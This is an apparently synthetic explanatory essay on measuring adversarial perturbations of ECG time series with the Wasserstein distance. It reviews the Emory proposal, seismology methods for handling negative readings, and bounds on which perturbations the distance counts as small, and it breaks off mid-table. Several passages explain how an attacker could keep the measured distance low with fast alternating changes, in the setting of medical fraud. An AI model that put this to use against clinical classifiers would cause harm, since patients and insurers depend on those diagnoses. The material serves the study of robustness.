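# Wasserstein distance as a measure of perturbation size for adversarial examples on time series

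## How is the size of an adversarial change to a signal usually measured?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a trained model misclassifies it, although a person would still classify it correctly. Researchers first found such inputs in 2013, for image classifiers, and have since built them for time series such as heartbeats, sensor readings and electricity use. They nearly always measure the size of the alteration with a norm, which compares the altered and original series sample by sample. A group at Emory University has proposed using the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, instead. It treats a signal as material spread along the time axis, and its value is the smallest total of mass times distance moved needed to turn one signal into the other. The group hopes that people will be less likely to notice changes that are small by this measure.

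### One heartbeat

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's voltage over time. A neural network might label a single beat, stored as 96 readings in order, as normal or abnormal. If x is the original beat and x′ is the altered one, the perturbation is the difference δ = x′ − x, which is also a list of 96 numbers. The attacker wants a perturbation that changes the label but is otherwise hard to spot. *ECGadv* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes hypothetical attackers such as a cardiologist who doctors recordings to get them past an insurer's checking software, or a hacker who corrupts data on its way from a home monitor to a diagnosis service in the cloud.

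Three norms are commonly used. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ₉₆|. L2, the ordinary Euclidean length, is the square root of the summed squares. L∞ is the largest single change. Two changes that are the same size under one norm can differ greatly under another. Raising all 96 readings by 0.1 gives an L1 of 9.6, an L2 of about 0.98 and an L∞ of 0.1. A spike of 0.98 on a single reading has about the same L2, but its L1 is about a tenth as large and its L∞ is almost ten times larger. An attacker can therefore change every reading slightly under a limit on L∞, but has more room for a few large changes under a limit on L1.

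Most of the attacks discussed here assume white-box access, in which the attacker can read the network's weights and compute its gradients (how its output responds to a small change in each reading). Wessell (2023) justifies this assumption on two grounds in an undergraduate honours thesis at Emory, *The Evaluation of Distance Metrics for Generating Adversarial Perturbations*. First, a defence that relies on secrecy fails once the secret is out. Second, an attacker without access can often train a local copy of the network from its outputs, attack the copy, and use the result against the original.

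Attacks are usually scored by their success rate, the share of altered inputs that the model misclassifies as the attacker intended. Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, count any wrong label as a success, whereas Wessell's attack aims at one chosen label. The two rules are equivalent when there are only two classes, but with five classes, four labels count as a success under the first rule and only one under the second, so the two rates are not comparable.

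### Two ways to search for a perturbation

One approach makes the perturbation as small as possible while pushing the model towards the wrong answer. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner gave it its standard form, here called the penalty attack:

minimise D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ)

D is the attacker's chosen measure of perturbation size. The term f is a misclassification penalty, equal to the network's highest raw score among the other classes minus its raw score for the attacker's target class. It stays positive until the target class has the highest score. The weight c sets the relative importance of the two terms. If c is too low, the optimiser mostly shrinks δ and the label never changes; if it is too high, the label changes but the perturbation is larger than necessary. Since the optimiser follows gradients, D needs a usable gradient too.

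The other approach fixes the size in advance. The attacker chooses a radius ε and looks for the perturbation that most increases the model's loss (its measure of error) among all those with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, a region known as a ball. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this in small steps:

x′ ← clip( x′ + α · sign(∇L(x′, y)) )

Here y is the correct label, L the loss and α the step size. Each step moves every reading up or down by α, whichever raises the loss, and then clips any reading that is more than ε from its original value. A single step of size ε is the older fast gradient sign method. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* calls PGD the most common algorithm for attacks under an L∞ bound. Part of its appeal is that clipping takes almost no computation. A ball defined by another measure needs its own method for moving outside points back into it.

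The ball search limits the size of the change and measures the success rate that results, while in the penalty search both size and success rate depend on c. Showing that one measure of size is better than another requires holding either the size or the success rate constant, which is awkward when the measures have different units.

### Why norms, and what is wrong with them

Researchers adopted norms for time series when they borrowed adversarial attacks from image recognition. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2019), Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues ran two of these attacks, the fast gradient sign method and an iterated version of it, on 85 public datasets. The attacks cut a network's accuracy by an average of 43.2% and 56.89%, respectively. Following the image papers, they set the radius to 0.1 "heuristically". According to *Temporally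 Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), early work on forecasting also adapted image attacks, replacing the image with a series and the classification loss with mean squared error.

The radius borrowed from images means something different for a voltage signal. For a pixel scaled between 0 and 1, a change of 0.1 is a tenth of the full range. A voltage has no such fixed range, as Chen and colleagues recognise in their formulation, so the size of a 0.1 change depends on how the recording was scaled.

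The case for norms is not very strong for images either. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) complain that researchers use L1, L2 or L∞ without investigating the choice, and call the link between pixel norms and human perception "not straightforward". On four image datasets, they found that norms with exponents of 1.3 to 1.5, between L1 and L2, gave the best compromise between changing few pixels and changing them smoothly.

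A further problem with signals comes from how people look at them. Chen and colleagues took an array of numbers between −1 and 1, changed a few of them by 0.1, and drew both versions as strips of grey and as line curves. The changes are much easier to see on the curves because each one makes a kink, while a slightly wrong shade of grey is easy to miss beside its neighbours.

Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, found that PGD left square-wave artefacts on ECG traces that no heart would produce. The update rule probably causes them, because it moves readings up or down in equal steps until they hit the limit, so δ ends up jumping between two levels. Two cardiac specialists who saw 100 pairs of a real trace and an altered one picked out the altered trace 95% of the time on average. When the attack averaged its changes over neighbouring readings, their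 accuracy was 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Two readers is a very small panel, but chance is unlikely to explain a 95% rate. That rate would presumably change with the radius, so it is evidence that specialists can spot L∞ attacks of that strength, not every L∞ attack.

The jitter can occur because rearranging the entries of δ leaves all of these norms unchanged. Suppose an attacker raises 48 of the 96 readings by 0.1 and lowers the other 48 by 0.1. If the raised and lowered readings alternate, the curve turns fuzzy along its whole length. If the first half is raised and the second half lowered, the beat keeps its shape apart from one small step in the middle. In both cases L1 is 9.6, L2 is 0.98 and L∞ is 0.1. The norms have the same weakness for the pixels of an image, but it is more conspicuous in signals. A measure that depends on the order of the entries could fix this, provided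 that it ranks the two perturbations as a human viewer would.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the point with their own example, in which two ECG curves are both at an L∞ distance of 2.88 from a third, but one looks much further away. The example is fair but limited. L∞ is the easiest norm to criticise this way because it depends only on the largest difference at any single reading, and the judgement of which curve looks further away is the paper's own.

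Engineers also object that an L∞ ball can include implausible changes. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, studied a network that helps to align equipment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Software rescales each stretch of signal and pads it with zeros before it reaches the network. An L∞ ball around this processed input includes changes to the padding, which no real signal could cause, and the researchers warn that such assumptions can lead to badly wrong estimates of the network's robustness. Instead of an L∞ ball, *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) uses random noise, a slow linear drift, missing readings and a change of amplitude, chosen after talks with domain experts. These changes represent what a sensor might do by accident, so they do not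 directly show what a person would overlook. Attacks that respect the structure of a series remain "an important research challenge" (*Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing*, 2026).

### What "less detectable" can mean

Papers on this subject describe changes as less detectable or less perceptible, which can mean three different things. The perturbation may be small in some metric, which anyone can compute. A person may fail to notice it, which requires an experiment with human readers to test. Or a statistical detector, a program that screens inputs for signs of tampering, may fail to flag it.

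The norm of a change doesn't necessarily match how noticeable it is to a reader or how easily a detector can catch it. Raising the whole beat by 0.1 gives a large L1 norm, but a reader sees the same curve slightly higher on the page, while a detector that checks the average voltage could catch the change at once. Han and colleagues' PGD examples stayed within the attack's L∞ limit, but the clinicians spotted nearly all of them.

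Noticing a change is also different from being misled by it. The clinicians in Han and colleagues' study judged that, on average, 246.5 out of 250 smoothed examples belonged to the same diagnostic class as the originals. The three cardiologists in Chen and colleagues' study gave every altered recording the same diagnosis as its original, but they noticed small disturbances, which they thought instrument noise might explain. Such results confirm that the network is wrong and the expert right, but they don't show whether the tampering would go unnoticed.

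Wessell distinguishes two kinds of evidence that a metric is useful. Attacks that use it could make less perceptible changes at the same success rate, or they could evade defences more often. The thesis looks only for the first kind of evidence. Wang and colleagues test their attack against a defence with a mathematical guarantee, but not against a detector. This is slightly surprising, because a doctoral dissertation from the same university, *Towards the Robustness of Deep Learning Systems Against Adversarial Examples* (Wang, 2022), presents two detectors. One is for electronic health records, and the other checks whether different kinds of data agree.

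### The Emory proposal and its data

Bounding attacks by Wasserstein distance began with images. According to Wang and colleagues, Eric Wong, Frank Schmidt and Zico Kolter started this work in 2019. They had no direct way to project an image onto a Wasserstein ball, so they approximated the projection. Single-channel signals are easier because the distance has an exact formula in one dimension. Wang's dissertation already has a chapter on the time-series version. Most of the evidence comes from two works that followed in 2023. The paper by Wang, Xiong and Lou adapts PGD, while Wessell's thesis adapts the penalty attack and adds a test with medical readers. Li Xiong co-wrote the paper and supervised the thesis, and Wessell thanks Wang and Lou for their support, so the two works are better read as one research programme than as independent checks on each other.

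Both papers also report results on the same three sets of single heartbeats from the UCR archive, a public collection of time-series benchmarks kept at the University of California, Riverside.

| Dataset | Readings per beat | Classes | Training / test beats | What the label records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG200 | 96 | 2 | 100 / 100 | Normal beat or myocardial infarction (heart attack) |
| ECG5000 | 140 | 5 | 500 / 4,500 | Shape of the beat: one normal class, four abnormal |
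| ECGFiveDays | 136 | 2 | 23 / 861 | Which of two days the beat comes from |

The entries for ECG5000 differ from both Emory works, which give the length as 160 and describe the classes as degrees of heart failure. ScaDS's *Long Short-Term Memory models for ECG data*, a teaching notebook, gives 140 readings and classes based on the beat's shape, and it traces all 5,000 beats to one 20-hour recording. The source database, PhysioNet's *BIDMC Congestive Heart Failure Database*, holds recordings from 15 subjects. ECGFiveDays comes from one 67-year-old man, and its classes are not "normal" and "abnormal". Two of the three datasets therefore appear to come from one person each.

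ECG200 is closest to the case described above. It has 133 normal beats and 67 from infarctions, according to RDocumentation's *ecg200*, a manual page for a statistics package, so always predicting "normal" would be right about two-thirds of the time. The four networks attacked in both Emory works reach between 83% and 91.6% accuracy on its test set. The same manual page lists the unit of time between readings as unknown, although the Emory works give a sampling rate of 125 readings a second. The time unit doesn't affect a norm, but a distance that depends on how far material moves along the time axis is measured in readings, and converting it to milliseconds would depend on that rate being correct.

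## How is the earth mover's distance between two signals defined and computed?

The earth mover's distance between two signals is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where each reading is a pile of earth as high as its value and moving one unit of earth to an adjacent reading takes one unit of work. Gaspard Monge posed the problem of rearranging such piles with the least work in 1781, and Leonid Kantorovich later gave it the form mathematicians now use.

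### Transport plans

A transport plan is a table of numbers γᵢⱼ, where γᵢⱼ is the amount of mass that goes from position i in the original signal x to position j in the altered signal x′. No entry can be negative. The amounts leaving position i must add up to xᵢ, and the amounts arriving at position j must add up to x′ⱼ. The cost of a plan is mass times distance, summed over the whole table, and the earth mover's distance is the lowest cost that any plan achieves:

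W1(x, x′) = min over γ of Σ γᵢⱼ · |i − j|

Monge's version required all the mass at one position to go to the same destination, which is sometimes impossible. Engquist and Yang (2021), in *Optimal Transport Based Seismic Inversion*, give the example of one unit at position 1 that has to become half a unit at each of positions 0 and 2. Kantorovich's table allows mass from one position to go to several destinations.

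Suppose the readings (2, 1, 0) have to become (0, 1, 2). One plan carries both units from the first position to the third, at a cost of 4. Another moves one unit from the first position to the second, one from the first to the third and one from the second to the third, which costs 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. No plan is cheaper, so W1 is 4. The quadratic Wasserstein distance W2 squares each distance before adding up, and takes the square root of the lowest total. The two plans then cost 8 and 6, so W2 is √6, or about 2.45. Squaring favours many short moves over a few long ones. (Most textbooks first divide each signal by its total, here 3, which would make W1 equal to 4/3.)

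### The running-sum formula

For two beats of 96 readings, the table has 9,216 entries, and finding the best one is a sizeable optimisation problem. In one dimension there is a shortcut. Look at the gap between reading i and reading i + 1. If the altered signal has 0.3 units less to the left of the gap than the original, at least 0.3 units must cross it, and each unit that crosses pays 1. The net amount that has to cross is the running sum of the perturbation, Sᵢ = δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δᵢ, without its sign. Adding up the gaps gives a cost that no plan can beat. A plan that matches mass in order from left to right achieves this cost, because it never sends mass both ways across the same gap. Hence

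W1(x, x′) = |S₁| + |S₂| + … + |Sₙ|

The last term is zero when the two signals have the same total. Wang et al. and Wessell both use this formula, which can be computed in one pass through the data.

Moving a single pulse of height 1 along a flat line shows how the distance differs from the norms. If the pulse moves from reading 3 to reading 4, δ is −1 at reading 3 and +1 at reading 4. The running sum is −1 at reading 3 and zero everywhere else, so W1 is 1. If the pulse moves from reading 3 to reading 5 instead, the running sum is −1 at readings 3 and 4, so W1 is 2, but the norms of δ are the same as before.

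| Pulse moves by | L1 | L2 | L∞ | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 reading | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 readings | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 readings | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 10 |

The pulse can be wider than one reading. Engquist and Froese (2013), in *Application of the Wasserstein Metric to Seismic Signals*, slid a triangular pulse along a line. The L2 distance between the original and shifted pulses stopped growing once they no longer overlapped, while W2 always equaled the shift.

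The formula for W1 depends on the signals only through δ, so the earth mover's distance on a line is technically a norm too, the L1 norm of the running sums. Unlike L1, L2 and L∞, it depends on the order of the entries. W2 has no running-sum formula because squared costs don't add up gap by gap. Moving one unit of earth across two gaps costs 4, not 2. A program can still compute W2 quickly by matching mass in order from left to right, but the answer depends on the signals themselves as well as on δ. If every reading in the earlier example increases by 1, the task is to turn (3, 2, 1) into (1, 2, 3). W1 is still 4, but the square of W2 falls from 6 to 4, because the extra earth in the middle allows every move to be a single step. Engquist and Yang note the same difference for signals in general.

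### Negative readings and unequal totals

A transport plan is defined only when every reading is zero or more and both signals have the same total. ECGs break the first condition because the trace dips below its baseline, and can break the second because an attacker's changes need not sum to zero. Wessell concedes in a footnote that the distance is technically undefined when the sums differ, but defends using it because it has worked well elsewhere in machine learning. The two works cited give this defence little support, since one is a method for training image generators, which compares true probability distributions, and the other is the Wasserstein attack on images, where brightness is never negative. Wang and colleagues describe no step that would make their ECGs non-negative or give them equal totals.

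Seismologists had this problem about ten years earlier. In full-waveform inversion, they guess how fast waves travel through the rock, simulate the vibrations that would reach the surface, and adjust the guess until the simulation matches the recording. If the simulated wave arrives more than half a wavelength early or late, an L2 comparison can lead them to match the wrong crest. They wanted a distance that falls steadily as one wave moves towards the other. That requirement is reasonable here too, because a distance that shrinks while two signals move apart is a poor measure of how far material has moved.

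### Repairs from seismology

The simplest way to handle negative values is to add a constant to both signals so that nothing is negative, then divide each signal by its total. Engquist and Froese decided against this because it would distort the transport map. They instead compared the positive parts of the two signals with each other, did the same for the negative parts, and added the results. But the distance then has a kink wherever a reading crosses zero, which makes it awkward for gradient-based methods. Yang, Engquist and colleagues therefore went back to adding a constant in *Application of Optimal Transport and the Quadratic Wasserstein Metric to Full-Waveform Inversion* (2017), and set it at about 1.1 times the absolute value of the lowest reading.

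The effect on W1 is mild if the perturbation is balanced, meaning its entries add up to zero. The constant cancels out of δ, and W1 is the running-sum formula divided by the new total. For a beat with 96 readings that average zero, a constant of 2 gives a total of 192. The ranking of perturbations to that beat stays the same, but the distances become much smaller and depend on the choice of constant.

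For W2 the distortion is worse. The added earth forms a layer under the whole signal, and earth from a peak can move into the trough next to it instead of to the matching peak in the other signal. The distance may then rise and fall as one signal slides past the other. Motamed and Appelö (2018), in *Wasserstein metric-driven Bayesian inversion with applications to signal processing*, tested this on a signal with a bump, a dip and another bump. When the three were narrow and separate, the distance had false minima, although it still led back to the right alignment from further away than L2 did. When they were wide enough to merge, the false minima disappeared. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but report that the method works "remarkably well" on realistic models of the ground.

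**Exponential and softplus scaling.** Another way to remove negative values is to replace each reading f with exp(bf) and then divide by the total. The positive number b controls how strongly the scaling stretches the peaks. The softplus function, log(exp(bf) + 1), is a gentler alternative that is close to a straight line for large positive readings. Both suppress the negative part of the signal. If b is 4 and the trace runs from −1 to 1, then before the division, a tiny change at the highest point counts about 3,000 times as much as the same change at the lowest point under exponential scaling, and about 55 times as much under softplus. An attacker could therefore redraw the dips of a heartbeat with little effect on the measured distance. To remedy this, Engquist and Yang suggest also applying the scaling to the upside-down signals and adding the two distances. They warn that a large b amplifies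 noise under exponential scaling, and suggest keeping the largest value of |bf| between 0.2 and 6.

*Seismic Inversion and the Data Normalization for Optimal Transport*, an earlier paper by Engquist and Yang (2018), combines the two approaches by applying a linear function to positive readings and an exponential to negative ones. This combination still suppresses the dips, but Motamed and Appelö thought it was probably the most robust of the five scalings they compared.

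Squaring a signal or taking its absolute value makes it nonnegative but erases the sign, so a beat and its mirror image below the baseline would be at distance zero. Dividing by the total adds another problem, which Li, Tang and colleagues (2022) show in *The Quadratic Wasserstein Metric With Squaring Scaling For Seismic Velocity Inversion* with a wave that reaches a receiver by two routes, one direct and one reflected. The real direct wave was slightly weaker than the simulated one, while the reflected waves should have been the same. Once both signals had the same total, the optimal transport plan moved the excess from the simulated direct wave to the unrelated real reflected wave. The researchers had to isolate the direct waves and compare only those. A heartbeat also has several separate waves, so rescaling could have the same effect if an attacker made one of them taller.

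**The Kantorovich-Rubinstein norm.** It is also possible to extend W1 to negative readings without changing the signals at all. Give each position i a value φᵢ, with the restriction that neighbouring values differ by at most 1. Moving one unit of earth by one position can then raise the total value of the earth by at most 1, so the gain in value can't exceed the cost of transport. Kantorovich's duality theorem adds that the best choice of values makes the two equal:

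W1(x, x′) = max over φ of Σ φᵢ · δᵢ

The right-hand side contains only δ, so it is defined even when readings are negative. Used this way, it is called the Kantorovich-Rubinstein norm, and for a balanced perturbation on a line it equals the running-sum formula. The Emory formula is therefore valid for ECGs as long as the perturbation is balanced.

This changes what the distance measures. In effect, the negative part of each signal joins the positive part of the other, so Engquist and Yang warn that the optimal plan may match a signal's peaks with its own troughs. For example, if a wiggle that goes up by 1 at one reading and down by 1 at the next is moved 40 readings later, the perturbation is −1, +1 at the old place and +1, −1 at the new one. The running sum is nonzero at only two readings, so the distance is 2. Moving the wiggle by a single reading also gives 2. For a pulse that stays above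 the baseline, the distance would be 40 times as large for a 40-reading shift as for a one-reading shift, but for the wiggle it carries no more information about the shift than L2 does. A heartbeat is less symmetrical than this wiggle, but its tallest peak usually has a dip on either side.

**Transport between points.** The last repair treats each reading as a point in the plane, with time as one coordinate and amplitude as the other. Every point has the same weight, so the two signals have equal totals, and a negative amplitude is just a lower position. The distance is the smallest total movement needed to match the points of one signal with those of the other. Computing it requires choosing how much a step in time counts relative to a change in amplitude. If time steps count very heavily, each point moves only in amplitude, and the result is an ordinary sample-by-sample norm. If they count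 for nothing, only the collection of amplitudes matters, not their order. Engquist and Yang say the method can behave well under shifts if the two directions are well balanced, but it loses the fast one-dimensional solution.

### What surplus mass costs

A perturbation that adds a single spike is not balanced. The running-sum formula still returns a number, but that number depends on the spike's position. If the spike has height h and sits at reading k of n, the running sum is h from reading k to the end, so the formula gives h × (n − k + 1). With 96 readings, a spike of 0.1 gives 9.6 at the first reading, 4.9 at the 48th and 0.1 at the last. L1, L2 and L∞ are 0.1 in every case.

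The formula treats surplus earth as if it had to travel to a dump just past the end of the signal. A shortfall adds the same amount to the distance, as if the missing earth had come from the dump. The dump is at that end only because the formula sums from left to right. Summing from right to left would put it before the first reading, and the late spike would then produce the larger distance. Nothing about how people read ECGs justifies either choice. Raising the whole beat by 0.1 leaves its shape intact but produces a distance of 465.6.

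Rescaling removes most of this lopsidedness. Once both signals are positive and have the same total, the earth mover's distance due to a spike is the spike's share of the total mass multiplied by its average distance from the original mass. For a nearly flat signal of 96 readings, that average is 47.5 readings for a spike at either end and 24 for one in the middle, so the largest earth mover's distance is about twice the smallest, rather than 96 times. The drawback is that dividing by a larger total slightly lowers all the other readings, so the comparison includes changes the attacker never made.

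A version of the Kantorovich-Rubinstein norm avoids both problems by also limiting the size of the values φᵢ. Motamed and Appelö credit this approach in seismology to Ludovic Métivier and co-authors. If the limit is λ, a unit of surplus adds λ to the distance wherever it is. The tradeoff is that moving a unit never adds more than 2λ, since removing it in one place and adding it in another adds λ each time. The Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao distance also lets mass appear and vanish with a penalty, but it still needs non-negative signals.

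Neither Emory work describes any of these steps. If their programs follow the formula as printed, a limit on the distance allows a single spike at the end of an ECG200 beat to be 96 times as high as one at the beginning.

### Other distances with the same name

A "Wasserstein distance" between two time series can also mean a distance between their power spectra, which describe how each signal's energy is spread over frequencies. *The Wasserstein-Fourier Distance for Stationary Time Series* (Cazelles, Robert and Tobar, 2020) uses W2 between two such spectra, each divided by its total energy. Energy is never negative and the division gives both spectra the same mass, so W2 can be applied directly. If all the energy moves up by 5 hertz, the distance is 5 hertz. A power spectrum contains no information about timing, and the division removes differences in loudness, so a signal is at distance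 zero from a delayed, time-reversed or louder copy of itself. The distance is therefore useful for sorting recordings by their rhythms, but not for limiting what an attacker may do to a single heartbeat.

The distance between two signals' value distributions is easily confused with the earth mover's distance between the signals themselves. To compute it, one sorts each signal's readings from lowest to highest, pairs them by rank and averages the absolute differences. This ignores the order of the readings in time, so the distance between a heartbeat and the same readings shuffled into noise would be zero.

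Wessell defines the distance by the running-sum formula, but the numbers in the thesis fit the value-distribution distance much better. One illustration shows two curves with a Wasserstein distance of 0.25, an L1 of 24.0 and an L2 of 2.45. Raising a 96-reading beat by 0.25 throughout would give exactly these values if the Wasserstein distance were computed between sorted values. The running-sum formula would give 1,164. The thesis uses this pair to show that the distance is small for curves that look alike, which would be badly wrong under its own definition.

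The thesis's results show the same mismatch. Each entry of δ is the difference between two successive running sums, so W1 is at least half of L1. Yet in one set of attacks on ECG200, the average Wasserstein distance is 0.006 and the average L1 is 0.197. Unless the two columns use different scales, the running-sum formula can't have produced the Wasserstein figure. It isn't clear whether the other distance was used only to measure the results or also in the attack.

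Wang and colleagues' paper has a similar discrepancy: it mentions altered beats at a Wasserstein distance of 0.01 in which the largest change to a single reading is 0.2. Under the running-sum formula, W1 is always at least as large as the largest single change, so it should be at least 0.2 here. Dividing by the number of readings, adding a constant and rescaling, or using sorted values would each be enough to explain the gap. Only using sorted values would discard the timing information that motivated the proposal.

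## Which changes does the distance count as small?

A balanced perturbation has a small earth mover's distance if each rise it makes in the curve has a matching fall nearby, even if it changes every reading. This follows from the running-sum formula in both works, whether or not the Emory programs used that formula.

### Same norms, different distances

Suppose again that an attacker raises half the readings of a 96-reading beat by 0.1 and lowers the other half by 0.1. If the raised and lowered readings alternate, the running sum goes 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0 and so on. Its entries add up to 4.8, which is W1. If the attacker raises the first 48 readings and lowers the last 48, the running sum climbs to 4.8 in the middle of the beat and then falls to zero. Its entries add up to 230.4, so W1 is 48 times as large as in the alternating case, although L1, L2 and L∞ are the same in both.

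In intermediate patterns, the attacker raises k readings in a row, lowers the next k and repeats. W1 is then 4.8 × k for any k that divides 48, so blocks of two give 9.6 and blocks of eight give 38.4.

Besides the lower limit of half of L1, W1 has an upper limit. Half of the L1 norm of a balanced perturbation is surplus earth, which must travel at least one reading and at most n − 1, so

½ · L1 ≤ W1 ≤ ½ · (n − 1) · L1

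*GANs with Conditional Independence Graphs* (2020) proves the same pair of bounds for probability distributions on any finite set of points, and credits Gibbs and Su with an earlier version. The alternating perturbation's W1 equals the lower limit because each raised reading is next to a lowered one. The half-and-half perturbation's W1 is well below the upper limit of 456, which would require a spike of 4.8 at one end of the beat and a dip of 4.8 at the other. But if no reading may change by more than 0.1, no balanced perturbation has a W1 above 230.4.

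Wang and colleagues illustrate their case with two ECG curves that they describe as close in Wasserstein distance but far apart in L1. Read literally, that description contradicts the lower limit on W1. It can only mean that W1 is low for a perturbation with that L1. They are right, though, that which of two perturbations is larger can depend on the measure. Alternating changes of 0.2 have an L1 of 19.2 and a W1 of 9.6, while a half-and-half change of 0.02 has an L1 of 1.92 and a W1 of 46.1.

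### Fast waves are cheap

Sine waves show the same pattern. Suppose the attacker adds a sine wave of height 0.1 that completes f cycles over the 96 readings. The running sum rises while the wave is positive and falls while it is negative. Doubling f halves the time the sum has to rise, so W1 is roughly 147/f.

| Cycles in 96 readings | L1 | L2 | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 0.69 | 146.6 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 0.69 | 36.5 |
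| 8 | 6.0 | 0.69 | 17.9 |
| 16 | 5.5 | 0.69 | 8.3 |
| 24 | 4.8 | 0.69 | 4.8 |

A slow wave that starts at its crest has a W1 about a third lower, because mass can then move away from each crest in both directions, but W1 is still inversely proportional to frequency. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives the limiting case for a continuous signal, in which the Wasserstein distance between a flat line and the same line with a sine wave added tends to zero as the wave's frequency increases, while half the L1 norm of the difference does not. In a sampled signal, W1 cannot fall below half the L1 norm.

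Fast oscillation is also the only way to keep W1 low without making the perturbation smaller in the ordinary norms. Sagiv and Steinerberger (2019) proved a general version of this in *Transport and Interface*: if moving a function's positive part onto its negative part takes little work, the function must be zero in many places. *Minimizing optimal transport for functions with fixed-size nodal sets* (2021) explains why L1 and L∞ both matter. A larger L1 norm means more mass to move, but a larger L∞ norm lets more of that mass sit close to where it must go.

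For a balanced perturbation on a line that changes sign K times, a short argument gives

W1 ≥ L1² / (4 · K · L∞)

Every unit of surplus has to cross a point where the perturbation changes sign, and each reading near that point can change by at most L∞. If L1 is 9.6 and L∞ is 0.1, an attacker needs at least 24 sign changes within the beat to keep W1 at or below 10.

### The same weighting in W2

Most of the theory concerns the quadratic distance W2 and relies on the negative Sobolev norm. To compute this norm, one splits the perturbation into waves, divides each wave's amplitude by its frequency, and takes the L2 norm of the result. Dividing by frequency amounts to integrating, apart from a constant factor, so on a line the negative Sobolev norm of a balanced perturbation is the L2 norm of its running sum, just as W1 is the L1 norm of that sum.

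For small perturbations, W2 is close to a weighted version of this norm. Greengard, Hoskins and colleagues (2022), in *On a Linearization of Quadratic Wasserstein Distance*, derive the approximation for smooth signals that are positive everywhere. On a line it becomes

W2² ≈ Σ Sᵢ² / xᵢ

where Sᵢ is the running sum and xᵢ is the height of the original signal. Where the earth is deep, many units can each move a short way to carry the same surplus, so the same perturbation has a smaller W2 on a tall peak than in a trough.

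Peyre (2011), in *Comparison between W2 distance and Ḣ⁻¹ norm, and localisation of Wasserstein distance*, showed that the link survives when perturbations are not small. W2 is never more than twice the weighted norm, whatever the two signals are. On an interval, there is also a limit in the other direction: if one of the signals never rises above b, the unweighted norm is at most 2√b times W2. If both signals have the same total and stay between two positive values a and b, the bounds are tighter:

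‖δ‖ / √b ≤ W2 ≤ ‖δ‖ / √a

where ‖δ‖ is the unweighted negative Sobolev norm. (Engquist and Yang quote these bounds without the square roots, but then the two sides don't scale in the same way when the time axis is stretched.)

If adding a constant puts the beat in the earlier example between 0.5 and 5, the bounds determine W2 to within a factor of √10, about 3.2. With each reading treated as a bar one unit wide, the negative Sobolev norm is 0.57 for the alternating perturbation and 27.2 for the half-and-half one, again a ratio of 48. W2 must therefore be at least 15 times larger for the half-and-half perturbation than for the alternating one.

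All of this assumes that mass is spread continuously over time. If a program puts each reading's mass at a single point, any mass that moves must move by at least one reading. When the signal's values are high enough that every move is a single step, W2² equals W1, so W2 falls only as one over the square root of the frequency.

### Why seismologists want this

If an attacker raises 48 readings by 0.1 and lowers 48 by 0.1 in a random order, W1 averages about 30. That is six times the value for strict alternation but about an eighth of the value for the half-and-half perturbation, because random ups and downs mostly cancel within a few readings.

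Engquist, Froese and Yang (2016) proved a version of this for W2 in *Optimal Transport for Seismic Full Waveform Inversion*. They divide a positive signal on an interval of length 1 into N equal pieces and add an independent random error to each piece. The errors are uniform between −c and c, where c is less than the signal's lowest value, and the noisy signal is then rescaled to a total of one. The expected W2² shrinks in proportion to 1/N, whereas the expected squared L2 distance before rescaling is c²/3 for any N. The proof uses running sums of the errors. The sum of i independent errors typically grows only like √i because many of them cancel.

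Engquist and Yang later stated the result for any noise with zero mean and variance η, for which the squared L2 distance is of order η and W2² is of order η/N. They add that it also holds for signals with negative readings if the signals average zero and one first adds a constant and rescales. *Analysis and Application of Optimal Transport For Challenging Seismic Inverse Problems* (2019) reports the same insensitivity for non-uniform noise.

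The original proof requires the errors to be independent, a condition the later statement omits. Zero mean alone is not enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether to raise the first half of the signal and lower the second, or the reverse. The error at each reading then has zero mean, but W2 does not shrink as the number of readings grows.

Seismologists like the property because real recordings are noisy, and a good model of the ground shouldn't have to reproduce the noise. In one simulation, Engquist and colleagues tried to recover twelve wave velocities from a noisy signal, starting from estimates that were each off by 0.25. Minimising W2 brought all twelve estimates to within 0.0091 of the true values.

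W2 has a drawback even in seismology. Engquist, Ren and Yang (2020) showed in *The quadratic Wasserstein metric for inverse data matching* that it makes reconstructions more robust to high-frequency noise but also blurs them, because real fine detail has high frequencies too. In a heartbeat recording, a narrow notch that matters for diagnosis could change the distance as little as electrical noise does.

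An attacker can exploit this property by deliberately choosing the alternating pattern instead of random noise. The advantage grows with the length of the signal, n. For changes of a fixed size, W1 is proportional to n for alternation, n^1.5 for random order and n² for the half-and-half pattern. The square-wave artefacts that specialists easily spotted in Han and colleagues' study would have a low W1 if they switched level every few readings. Using W1 to measure perturbation size therefore assumes, without testing it, that people see fast changes less easily than slow ones.

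### Time shifts against jitter

The argument for the metric is that a series with a slightly delayed peak should count as close to the original. Such a delay might well look natural on an ECG.

Whether W1 makes a shift count as relatively small depends on which norm it replaces. For example, a signal of 96 readings might be flat except for a narrow peak with readings 1, 3, 1. Moving the peak one reading later moves five units of mass by one place, so W1 is 5. Alternating jitter of height 0.10 across the whole signal has the same W1. The table gives, for each measure, the height of jitter that is the same size as this move. A higher number means the move counts as larger relative to jitter.

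| Peak moves by | L1 | L2 | L∞ | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 reading | 0.06 | 0.32 | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 readings | 0.08 | 0.46 | 3.00 | 0.21 |
| 5 readings | 0.10 | 0.48 | 3.00 | 0.52 |

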